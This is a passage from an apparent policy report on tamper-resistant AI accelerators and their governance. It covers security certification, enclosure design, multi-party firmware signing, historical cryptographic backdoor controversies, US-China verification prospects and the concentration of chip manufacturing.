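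A separate rating, attack potential, shows how strong an attacker the product can withstand. Evaluators give an attack points for the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. On the general scale, 10 points make an attack "enhanced-basic", 14 "moderate", 20 "high" and 25 "beyond high". Two invented attacks on a chip show how the points add up:

| Factor | One expert, one month | Several experts, five months |
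|---|---|---|
| Time | 4 | 15 |
| Skill | 6 | 8 |
| Knowledge of the design (public) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the chip (unlimited) | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment (specialised) | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 14, moderate | 27, beyond high |

The highest rating covers attacks of up to 24 points, so it gives no assurance against the team of experts, even though five months of their work would cost a government very little.

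For smart cards, evaluators use a stricter version of the scale that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. That distinction would suit AI chips well, because a single successful attack is enough to expose a secret model, whereas a cap on training fails only if the attack is easy to repeat thousands of times.

OCP S.A.F.E. is a newer and lighter system from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. A vendor hires a reviewer from an approved list, and the reviewer publishes a short report that includes the hash of the firmware it examined. An inspector could compare that hash with the one in a chip's attestation. The widest reviews, called Scope 3, include physical attacks. The independent test that PUFsecurity's root-of-trust component passed was a Scope 3 review, but the company's announcement gives no measure of how strong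 the simulated attacker was, so the result is weaker evidence than a Common Criteria rating.

### Who tests, who pays and how long it takes

Independent laboratories approved by a US accreditation programme do the testing for FIPS 140-3. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The laboratory sends its results to a joint US and Canadian programme, which questions them and issues the certificate.

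In 2026, NIST's fee for reviewing test results ranges from $16,000 for a new level 1 module to $19,000 for level 4. The laboratory and consultants cost far more. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* puts the full cost at $200,000 or more and the time at 18 to 30 months. Spread over 100,000 chips, $200,000 is $2 a chip, so the delay matters more than the money. Certification could take up half of the three to four years that an accelerator generation is useful at the frontier.

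Much of the delay has been time spent waiting in a queue. In a conference talk, Lawlor (2025) estimated that about 15 people were handling a list of 236 modules. The Nitro Card Security Engine is part of the Amazon system that Petrie and Aarne take as a precedent for FlexHEG. According to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, it spent at least 377 days on the list, including 329 waiting for the review to start.

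The queue has since shortened. NIST's *Modules In Process List* for 30 November 2026 has 181 modules. Of the 13 awaiting review, eight had reached that stage in November, though four had been there since 2025. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reports that SafeLogic submitted a software module on 19 May. By mid-November, the module was already in the comment stage.

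A certificate also applies only to a particular version of a chip, so a firmware update that fixes a flaw needs further review. Until that review is finished, the owner must choose between a certified chip and a repaired one. A standard should set a deadline for reviewing urgent fixes and let chips run them in the meantime. Certifying one small guarantee processor that several accelerators can share would take less time than certifying each accelerator from scratch.

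### Which certificates count abroad

ISO/IEC 19790 is an international standard, but its certificates are not automatically valid everywhere. Each national authority chooses which cryptographic methods it approves. For example, a Chinese authority might require SM2 signatures and an American one ML-DSA. ISO/IEC states that conformity does not imply "mutual acceptance of compliant products".

Common Criteria certificates are recognised more widely. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and India, have agreed to accept one another's certificates, but only up to the second assurance level, or the fourth where they wrote the profile together. Those levels cover only attacks of basic or enhanced-basic potential, so they would not cover even the lone expert in the example, who scores 14 points. China is not part of the arrangement, although its national standard follows the same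 criteria.

European Union members recognise much stronger ratings from one another. The EU's certification scheme, the EUCC, has applied since February 2025 and uses the Common Criteria with two levels, "substantial" and "high". Every member state must accept the certificates. The scheme reserves its top resistance ratings mainly for smart cards and for devices in a protective casing, such as payment terminals. A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure might count as such a device, but a bare accelerator probably would not.

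The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on most digital products on the European market, with the main duties due to apply from December 2027. It requires outside assessment for tamper-resistant processors, and the Commission may later demand an EU certificate for devices in protective casings. This could give chipmakers a commercial reason to pay for certification. But the Act protects buyers from attackers and careless manufacturers, so compliance would not show that a chip can resist tampering by its buyer.

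None of these arrangements would lead Washington and Beijing to accept each other's certificates. The two governments could still agree on a test method, have one laboratory from each side test the same chips, and approve the chips only if both laboratories were satisfied. Testing would cost about twice as much, or perhaps $4 a chip in the example above.

### When the attacker owns the chips

The existing scales allow for attackers with physical access. ISO/IEC 19790 covers settings from a guarded building to an unprotected location, and the Common Criteria can assume unlimited access to the product. But like most attestation standards, they assume that the owner wants the protection to work. For instance, levels 3 and 4 of FIPS 140-3 require each operator to prove their individual identity to the module. This keeps out intruders but not a hostile owner, because the owner appoints the operators.

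A state under a treaty can also spend years practising tampering on as many of its own chips as it likes, even if it destroys hundreds. It may have helped design the hardware, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a participating state could steer the design towards a weakness that only its own experts know about.

Ansari divides adversaries into three classes, and a standard could ask for different evidence against each:

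| Adversary | Likely approach | Evidence a standard could require |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding a rule | Firmware flaws and disguised workloads | Certified secure boot and signed firmware, with surprise inspections |
| Well-funded groups outside government | Physical attacks on selected chips | A level 3 or 4 enclosure, or a high attack-potential rating |
| States | Specialised laboratories, or a weakness planted in design or manufacture | Published designs, repeated testing by rival states, and inspections |

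No existing certificate is meant for the last class. A suitable test would give each party's laboratories real chips and the full design, and ask them to report how long the first success took, how long each further chip would take and what traces remained. But a state that found a way in would have good reason to report failure and keep the method for itself. The results would therefore give only an upper limit on how hard an attack is, so parties should set inspection intervals with a wide margin.

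### What engineers can build

In November 2026 AMD announced Versal TR, a group of adaptive chips whose circuits customers can reconfigure after manufacture. A second piece of silicon full of sensors covers the whole back of the main chip, which will not start if someone removes the cover or tampers with it. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that similar shields have existed for years but were expensive and custom-made. AMD would sell one as a standard part, and customers can develop on the ordinary version today and switch to the shielded one later.

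These AMD chips are intended for markets including defence and data-centre networking. Because they are not AI accelerators, they are a better model for a guarantee processor than for the chip it supervises. Petrie and Aarne already suggest reconfigurable chips for that role, because outsiders can audit the configuration. Nobody can test AMD's claims yet, since samples are not due until the second half of 2027. AMD says that tamper-resistant does not mean tamper-proof and that the protection covers only specified attacks. It does not promise this protection for its server processors.

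Protecting a whole accelerator is harder because it gives off so much heat. Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts, and air cooling would need openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest running coolant pipes through the enclosure wall, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop and passing its heat to a second circuit at the wall.

They also compare enclosures of different sizes. An enclosure around a single chip is the hardest to get past, but it needs the vendor's help. One around a rack is quicker to design because racks have standard dimensions, but a single breach exposes dozens of accelerators. Technicians also cannot replace a failed part without breaking the seal. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected stops. A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators inside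 it, which raises its price.

The enclosure's wall can contain a fine conducting mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. If the device derives its secret key from those properties, damage to the mesh destroys the key, even without a battery. Reading the mesh this way can take seconds, so a fast attacker might get through before the reading finishes. Active sensors react in about a thousandth of a second but need a battery that lasts as long as the device.

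A charged capacitor could disable the accelerator by burning out critical circuits. This could be added to existing designs, but a false alarm would destroy an expensive chip, and possibly every chip in a rack. A standard would have to limit false alarms much more strictly than failed licence renewals, which an owner can fix.

Petrie and Aarne think that a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years, after two to ten person-years of work to adapt existing seals, locks and cameras. They treat a tamper-responsive enclosure that could stop a state from tampering as a separate project and give no date for it. The enclosure that supports verification is therefore much closer to ready than the one that would enforce a limit on a government that has left the agreement.

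### Planning for hardware that fails

Physical attacks have succeeded against secure-computing hardware already in use, including products whose makers never claimed to resist them. A standard should therefore require every certificate to state whether it covers attacks by the chip's owner. Where a limit must constrain the owner, the standard should reject certificates that exclude physical attacks.

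An international standard should also assume that someone will eventually open a certified chip. Certificates need an expiry date and a repeat test, because attacks get cheaper with time. The US programme set 22 September 2026 as the expiry date for all certificates under the previous version of its standard.

The hardest decision is what to do with chips already installed when a certificate fails. If 100,000 accelerators depended on a broken enclosure, switching them all off would punish honest owners and might shut down hospitals and banks, but leaving them alone would let violators use them without enforced limits. The parties could agree in advance to keep such chips running under more frequent inspections, except that chips holding the most capable models must stop until their owners have moved the weights to secure hardware.

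## Who controls the keys, the rules and the text of the standard

The better a chip resists tampering, the more its owner depends on whoever writes its instructions. A government that buys sealed chips from a rival cannot remove a rule it dislikes and might not find a hidden one. Before accepting such chips, it would want to know who controls the keys, the rules and the text of the standard.

| Power | What the holder could do | What a distrustful state would need to see |
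|---|---|---|
| Signing firmware | Install software that stops counting, spies on the owner or disables the chip | Source code it can compile and match to the signed version, a public log of every version, and proof that nobody can sign alone |
| Changing the rules | Tighten a cap, forbid a type of work or exempt a friend | Who votes, how many votes a change needs, how long a rule lasts and what happens when it expires |
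| Drafting the standard | Choose the algorithms, constants and tests that every later chip inherits | A published reason for each choice, and the right to use its own algorithms |

One company can control the keys, the rules and the text of the standard. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips' security functions, signs the firmware and decides what the firmware allows. A treaty could give these powers to different bodies, but could not separate them completely. If an international council signed a file of limits and the vendor signed the firmware that reads it, the vendor could still sign firmware that ignores the file. New firmware should therefore need at least as many signatures as a rule change.

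### The Clipper chip

The US government announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones, in 1993. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it so that officials could listen to encrypted calls. Two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key. During a call, the chip sent a "law enforcement access field", which contained that call's key, encrypted so that the two halves together could unlock it.

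According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support collapsed after an AT&T researcher, Matt Blaze, revealed a design flaw in 1994. The flaw let users keep the government out. The centre wrongly describes it as allowing unauthorised access through the back door. The receiving chip checked the access field with a checksum of only 16 bits, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 65,000 attempts on average. The call stayed encrypted, but officials could not recover its key. A limit on AI chips would also face owners who want to use the hardware without the control.

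The US government had announced that it would have access to communications encrypted with Clipper. Critics also suspected that the cipher had a hidden weakness. The NSA kept the cipher secret until 1998, and nobody has found such a weakness since. Clipper already split each key between two US agencies, which protected Americans against a rogue official in one of them. Foreign buyers had no protection from the US government, because both agencies answered to it.

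### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can reconstruct the keys. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that NIST published in 2006 and that also entered an ISO standard, used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it had a secret number r and calculated:

output = first coordinate of rQ, with 16 bits removed

next internal state = first coordinate of rP

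If whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ, they could recover rQ from one output by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits and checking the candidates against the next output. Multiplying rQ by d gives rP, which reveals the next internal state and all later output. Calculating d from P and Q alone is infeasible, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone knows it.

Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness. NIST advised against using the generator that year and later withdrew it. The mathematics of the trapdoor is certain, but no public evidence proves that the NSA kept d. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) therefore describes deliberate weakening as speculation.

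They list DES, an American cipher from the 1970s, as another suspected case. The NSA changed the cipher's tables without explanation, and for more than a decade outsiders could not tell whether the changes strengthened or sabotaged it. They turned out to protect it against an attack that academics had not discovered at the time of the changes, although the cipher's short key did make it weaker.

### Simon and Speck at ISO

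In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two ciphers for small devices, which the United States later proposed for an ISO/IEC standard. Experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel objected that the NSA had not explained its design choices well enough, and Dual_EC_DRBG had made them unwilling to take the agency's word. The Americans offered to drop the weaker versions, but the committee rejected the ciphers in 2018.

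No published attack breaks either full cipher, and nobody has shown that either contains a back door. Another ISO/IEC subcommittee published standards that year for using the ciphers in radio tags. Suspicion of a back door was still enough to defeat a proposal from one of the most capable designers in the field. A metering circuit or enclosure designed by a single government could meet the same resistance, even if it were sound.

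### China's own security module

China developed its own Trusted Cryptography Module as an alternative to the TPM, the security chip that stores and signs hashes. It used Chinese algorithms, while the TPM version that became an ISO/IEC standard in 2009, over China's objections, relied on RSA and SHA-1. China also had a commercial interest, since a national module gave business to Chinese suppliers. Chinese officials suspected that foreign security chips might give outsiders access to Chinese computers, but no public evidence shows that the TPM does this.

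The next version of the TPM let manufacturers choose among algorithms, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4. China was among the countries that backed it as an ISO/IEC standard in 2015. This choice made it easier for China to support a common text, though it did not prove that any particular TPM worked as claimed.

### China's questions to Nvidia

The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over its H20 accelerator, designed to comply with US export limits. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator cited unnamed American experts who had described Nvidia's technology for tracking and remotely disabling chips as mature. The regulator demanded that Nvidia explain "backdoor safety risks". *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (China Daily, 2025) also mentions US lawmakers' calls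 for "tracking and positioning" functions in exported chips.

Nvidia denied that its chips gave anyone a remote way to access or control them. BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) reports that the company repeated the denial about a week later in a post in English and Chinese. The regulator gave no public evidence that the H20 contained such a function.

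Beijing's concern about American plans had some basis. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the original Senate version of the Chip Security Act told two departments to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The version now in Congress would not direct Commerce to require a kill switch. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster plans a stricter bill next year, under which every advanced processor would have to verify a licence before connecting. If a US agency issued the licences, American law would require the kind of control that Beijing said it feared.

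### Explaining every choice

After Dual_EC_DRBG, a standards body should not accept an unexplained constant. Designers can calculate constants from a public source, such as the digits of pi, using a published method that leaves them little freedom to plant a weakness. They can also record why they rejected the alternatives. Aarne and Petrie argue that justifying each choice in detail would make back doors much harder to hide.

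If an American chip signs its reports only with an American-approved algorithm such as ML-DSA, and a Chinese chip only with SM2, each side's inspectors have to trust the other side's algorithm. Each chip could instead sign every report with both algorithms, much as Caliptra 2.1 signs each certificate with two schemes. To fool an inspector, a forger would then have to break the algorithm that inspector trusts.

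### Adapting an existing design or drawing a new one

Aarne and Petrie expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. For the permanent standard, it could adapt existing designs or develop a new one jointly. Adapting looks faster and cheaper, but companies designed commercial security modules in a hurry to release products and with weaker attackers in mind. The security functions may also depend so heavily on a vendor's proprietary design that other manufacturers cannot copy them.

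Open-source projects avoid some of these problems. Aarne and Petrie name OpenTitan, Caliptra and seL4, a small operating-system core, as possible foundations. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), the first FlexHEG proposal, describes work on an open-source demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, although the unit was not meant to provide full security.

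Open code lets a Chinese laboratory examine an American design without asking permission. But open code doesn't show that a finished chip matches the design, and a subtle flaw can go unnoticed even in published code. If all of a proprietary accelerator's data had to pass through an open guarantee processor, only that processor and the path around it would need full review, and the accelerator's design could remain a trade secret.

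A joint design takes longer, but every participant could question the others' choices as they made them. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the secure enclosure, because engineers have no mathematical proof that a casing will resist attack. They suggest adapting existing designs for the firmware and the logic of the guarantee processor while collaborating on new physical defences. Rival blocs that could not collaborate might instead build duplicate processors that check each other.

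### A signature scheme with seven governments

In a k-of-n scheme, n parties each hold a private key, and a chip accepts an update only if at least k of them have signed it. For example, the United States, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Britain and a bloc of smaller states could hold one key each, with five signatures required. In the FlexHEG design, a rule change is a firmware update, so the same procedure covers rule changes and other firmware updates.

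1. Engineers publish the source code of the update.
2. Each party compiles it and checks that the hash matches the proposed file.
3. The parties that approve sign the file with their private keys.
4. The chip checks the signatures against seven public keys stored during its assembly, and installs the update if at least five are valid.

If any five of seven parties can sign an update (n = 7, k = 5), a thief would have to steal keys from five of them. Updates would still go through if two parties lost their keys or refused to sign. Blocking an update takes n − k + 1 parties, which is three here. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, but two parties could not block an update, because the other five could still sign it.

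The other parties could outvote China or the United States under this scheme. Of the 21 possible groups of five among the seven parties, six exclude China and six exclude the United States. A group without China could approve a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly in China. To prevent this, the parties could give China and the United States three votes each and the other five one each, and require nine of the 11 votes. If either power voted no, only eight votes would remain, so nothing could pass. The two powers together would have six votes, so they would still need three of the other parties.

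Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, and their basic design requires every approver to sign. The limits can then be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant member will accept. A state that secretly found a way around the hardware could also refuse to sign the repair, leaving itself the only one free of the limits. Neither voting system can prevent this while giving every major power a veto.

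The parties would also have to watch whoever installs the public keys. A factory worker who added an eighth key, or replaced one of the seven, could change who controls the chip. A standard could require every chip's signed report to include a hash of its key list, and inspectors could open a sample of chips to check that the reports were accurate.

### Rules that expire

Multiple signatures do little if owners can keep running old firmware. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips should stop working unless they install an update about every three months. Aarne and Petrie consider having the earliest versions expire after one month, so that engineers can fix faults quickly.

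When each version expires, anyone who can block the next update has power over the others. If the parties disagreed, every chip would stop, and a state with a veto could demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie therefore let a smaller number of approvers extend the current version than an update would require.

The number of signatures required to extend a version of the rules has to guard against two abuses. If only two of the seven parties had to sign, two could secretly extend the old version for chips at a hidden site after all seven had agreed on stricter rules. Those chips could not detect that newer rules existed. If six had to sign, two parties could threaten to shut down everyone's chips by refusing. If four had to sign, either abuse would take four parties.

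The balance is worse in small groups. With three approvers and a majority of two, any two could coerce the third. Attestation would help reveal chips with old firmware, except for chips that an owner claimed were lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

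### A fallback rule set

When its firmware expires, a chip could keep working under a permanent, restrictive set of rules. Petrie and colleagues propose a fallback that limits only cluster size. Aarne and Petrie add that some workloads could stay permitted permanently, such as running models the parties had already found safe, and compare the fallback to a bill of rights.

A hospital could then keep running an approved diagnostic model during a diplomatic dispute. Smaller states might also accept a system in which they had no veto, since an unwelcome rule could not take away all their computing power. Large states would find the fallback less reassuring because it would bar them from frontier research. The fallback is also technically difficult, and Aarne and Petrie do not expect it in early versions.

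If a permanent rule is too generous, no one can tighten it later. As training methods improve, a cluster at the fallback limit could train more capable models every year. The parties should therefore set the limit low and put large services on a list of approved workloads.

Aarne and Petrie describe another arrangement, a ratchet, under which rules can only be loosened. Chip owners would know that nobody could tighten the rules later, but the parties could not respond to a new danger or force anyone to install a security fix. A ratchet would suit an agreement that began with very strict limits after an accident and relaxed them as evidence accumulated.

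### Would someone abuse the control?

Opponents of any standard remote control argue that somebody other than its intended holder will eventually use it. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* compares a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. It accepts optional software that the customer controls, but calls hardwired controls a permanent flaw and a single point of failure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could locate or disable chips in American hospitals, military systems and infrastructure, and that old chips would keep the weakness.

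In 2015 Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers found that the firewalls used Dual_EC_DRBG and that someone had replaced the generator's point Q. If that person knew the matching d, they could have decrypted customers' traffic.

Those meant to hold the keys or write the rules are also a danger. A government could refuse licences to a political opponent, or an alliance could write rules favouring its own companies. Aarne and Petrie accept that whoever controlled a worldwide system could abuse it. They would put the controls only in specialised AI chips, never in personal devices, and prefer verification to enforcement where verification is enough. A chip that can only sign reports gives nobody the power to switch it off. Its owner would know what each report contained and could refuse to send it, although a company under an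 authoritarian government could not safely refuse that government.

Where a licence is necessary, one proposal is to accept one from any of several major states. Someone's chips would then be disabled only if all those states refused to license them. This protects dissidents and small countries well, but it weakens enforcement because one friendly government could keep a violator's chips running. Rule changes should therefore need many signatures, while a licence to continue ordinary work could need only one.

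Petrie and colleagues address the fear of spying by ruling out any secret contact with the manufacturer or a regulator. Owners could compile updates from public code and run their chips without an internet connection. Aarne and Petrie argue that governments alarmed enough to build such a system would otherwise impose some oversight on their own, and that a shared system could protect privacy better. That argument is weak for a company whose government is not yet alarmed.

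Requiring several signatures removes the single keyholder that Nvidia objects to, but it does not protect against a flaw in the code that checks the signatures. An attacker who found such a flaw would need no keys. The same risk exists today in firmware that a single vendor signs, but a control that can stop a chip would make such a flaw more damaging. This is a good reason to leave an off-switch out of any standard whose members only want reliable reports.

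### What Washington and Beijing might accept

An agreement would have to cover Chinese AI chips as well as American ones. Eastland reports that Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, so American control over exported chips would apply to a shrinking share of Chinese computing. Washington would need the same assurances about Huawei's firmware keys that Beijing wants about Nvidia's.

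The two governments are far from that. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to Broadband Breakfast's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). In the same report, Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, favours more dialogue on AI. After a summit later that month, the governments agreed to continue talks and set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the former US official Chris McGuire suggests this may be close to the most the relationship allows.

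The former US diplomat Kimmel writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that China may regard proposals to declare computing power or pause training as a covert way to contain it, and that it hesitates to offer the transparency that arms control requires. Kimmel also recalls that in 2015 the US and China promised not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Neither side trusted the other to judge intent, so the promise was unenforceable.

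It is easier to check a promise about a number than a promise about intent. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that each country could check. The Chinese and Western researchers who wrote it, who do not speak for either government, describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. They say that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry.

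The proof-based approach has support in China. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Tsinghua University article, that cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can also support tamper-evident records of which model someone ran. A chip that proved only how many operations it had run and which firmware version it had would fit this approach, provided China could inspect the code and use its own algorithms. American officials would probably also want inspections, because a proof from known chips does not reveal hidden ones.

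Both sides might more easily accept equipment that observes a data centre from outside the chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes narrow-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a separate, mutually verified data centre for private calculations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that captures network traffic through taps so that inspectors can check it later. Under *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, confidential data would never leave the monitored site, even encrypted, and the parties would disclose only what they had agreed on in advance. Such equipment can work with existing chips, and neither government would need to sign firmware for the other's accelerators. But it could not stop a forbidden job, and the site would need strict physical security. Bucknall,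 Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that verification mechanisms and shared protocols are especially suitable for joint work between rivals.

Verification would also leave each side free to respond if the other cheated, whereas chips with binding rules could leave the honest side locked in while it looked for a way out. Aarne and Petrie use a simple model in which keeping an agreement is worth 1 to a state and losing the race is worth 0. Cheating does not pay if:

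value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × cheater's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5, the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent and the cheater has a 75 per cent chance of winning, the result is 1.01, so cheating is slightly better than complying. If the other side detects the violation early and the cheater's chance of winning falls to 60 per cent, the result is 0.81, so complying is better. The figures are illustrative, but they show why quick detection could matter more to a suspicious government than a lock on its rival's chips.

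How much checking is enough remains a political decision. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Negotiators on AI chips could likewise start by verifying chip counts and firmware versions at declared sites, and leave shared control of the rules until both sides have tested the hardware.

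## How dependent AI chips are on single manufacturers

Whoever holds the signing keys, most of the chips would still come from one manufacturer. TSMC makes nearly all leading accelerators outside China. Governments and buyers often call for more diversity, but they use the word for four different arrangements:

- vendor diversity, where several companies design and sell accelerators;
- foundry diversity, where several companies can manufacture the same design;
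- site diversity, where one foundry has plants in several places;
- country diversity, where plants that can do the same work are in several countries.

### Many vendors, one foundry

Nvidia and AMD sell competing accelerators, so buyers have some vendor diversity. This protects them if one vendor raises its prices, refuses to sell or ships a faulty design, but not if TSMC stops production. According to Epoch AI, TSMC makes Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips on its 4 nm lines, Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's sixth-generation chip on 5 nm, and AMD's MI350 and Google's seventh-generation chip on 3 nm. If TSMC stopped, AMD could not make up for Nvidia's lost output because it would have lost its own.

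The vendors also compete for the same production. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, joked to customers on 4 December 2026 that there were no wafers left to share. A few minutes later, on the same stage, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, asked for more.

Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems, is a rare case of a leading-edge chip with more than one foundry. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung has completed its own version for manufacture in Texas. TSMC makes another version from a separate layout.

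### A TSMC plant in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4 nm chips since late 2024. It makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips and chips for AMD and Apple, according to Lahiri in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?*. Because TSMC runs the plant with the same processes, it adds a manufacturing site without adding another foundry company.

Making chips in Arizona does not yet provide full country diversity. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, and Saleem (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the Arizona chips are flown to Taiwan for that step. A chip made this way depends on both places. If each had an independent 2 per cent chance of a long stoppage in a given year, the chance of at least one stopping would be almost 4 per cent. If each place could make finished chips by itself, the chance of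 both stopping that year would be 0.04 per cent.

Several projects could close the gap in US advanced packaging. TSMC aims to have advanced packaging in Arizona before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). It has signed a ten-year agreement with the packaging company Amkor to expand US capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026). Amkor plans to finish the second phase of its Arizona campus by the end of 2029. GlobalFoundries will start making interposers, the silicon bases that connect processors to memory, in New York State for TSMC in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. A complete US production line at scale therefore looks unlikely before 2028 or 2029.

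The newest nodes will take longer to reach Arizona. TSMC's second plant there, for 3 nm chips, is expected to start volume production in the second half of 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase*. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* that the third will not begin to receive equipment until September 2027. The City of Phoenix says that Arizona will have about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and below once the company completes its announced plants. TSMC has no timeline for spending the $265 billion it has pledged, according to AP's *Trump highlights jobs tied to AI boom in Arizona*.

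### The main producers at each step

**Leading-edge logic.** Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make leading-edge chips, and Mint puts TSMC's share above 90 per cent. TSMC makes nearly all its 2 nm chips in Taiwan. AI accelerators rely on leading-edge capacity, but Epoch AI estimates that those from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of the world's 3 to 5 nm production in 2025, and that phones and other products took most of the rest. In an emergency, governments could in principle divert production from phones to accelerators.

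**Advanced packaging.** The same four companies used over 90 per cent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method. CoWoS capacity rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. DIGITIMES predicted in 2025 that a shortage in 2026 was fairly unlikely. That forecast looks wrong, because in August 2026 The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* still called packaging the industry's tightest bottleneck.

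Customers have some alternatives. I-Connect007's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* reports that orders TSMC could not fill have gone to Amkor and SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company. Intel's method, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the base instead of using a full-size interposer. It should be cheaper if yields are comparable, but TrendForce's *Advanced Packaging* (2026) notes that its performance and reliability have yet to be proven at scale. Intel plans to produce the latest version in high volume for customers in 2027.

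SK Hynix had 50 per cent of the high-bandwidth memory market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 per cent and Micron 18 per cent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent. Buyers therefore have more choice than they did, but about five sixths of the supply still comes from two South Korean companies. China's CXMT had 9 per cent of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory that is stacked to make high-bandwidth memory, in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

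The memory makers depend partly on the same foundries as the accelerator vendors. Each stack of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits on a base die, a logic chip that controls it, and SK Hynix agreed in 2024 to have TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4 generation.

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. It sold 17 in the third quarter of 2026 for about €4.1 billion, or roughly €240 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*. ASML expects demand to exceed its planned supply in 2027 and 2028, so a new foundry would have to compete with TSMC and Samsung for machines. ASML also depends on a single German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors, as Eichengreen and colleagues point out in Mint.

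TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research company, estimated that Synopsys had 31 per cent of the chip design software market in 2024, Cadence 30 per cent and Siemens 13 per cent.

### Samsung, Intel, Rapidus and SMIC

Samsung already has a 2 nm process, but Counterpoint Research says the company's main task is still to improve the yield, the share of chips that work. Samsung's Texas plant is about two years late. World Journal's *三星德州晶片廠據傳最快12月試產 二號廠也將動工* reports that trial production could start there in December 2026 and volume production in 2027. Liang (2026) argues in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* that yields at the plant will determine whether orders from Tesla and possibly Broadcom lead to a wider recovery.

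Samsung plans to open a second Texas plant in 2030, but it may not add much spare capacity for accelerators. The News International's *Samsung targets second Texas plant to produce HBM base dies* reports that customers have already booked all of the plant's planned output, mostly for AMD's memory base dies.

Intel began volume production on its 18A process, roughly equivalent to 2 nm, in Arizona in 2025, at first for its own processors. That year it warned that it might abandon the next process, 14A, if it could not win a major outside customer. Customers hesitate to place large orders before a new process has achieved good yields. Intel does have the advantage that it can also package chips in the United States.

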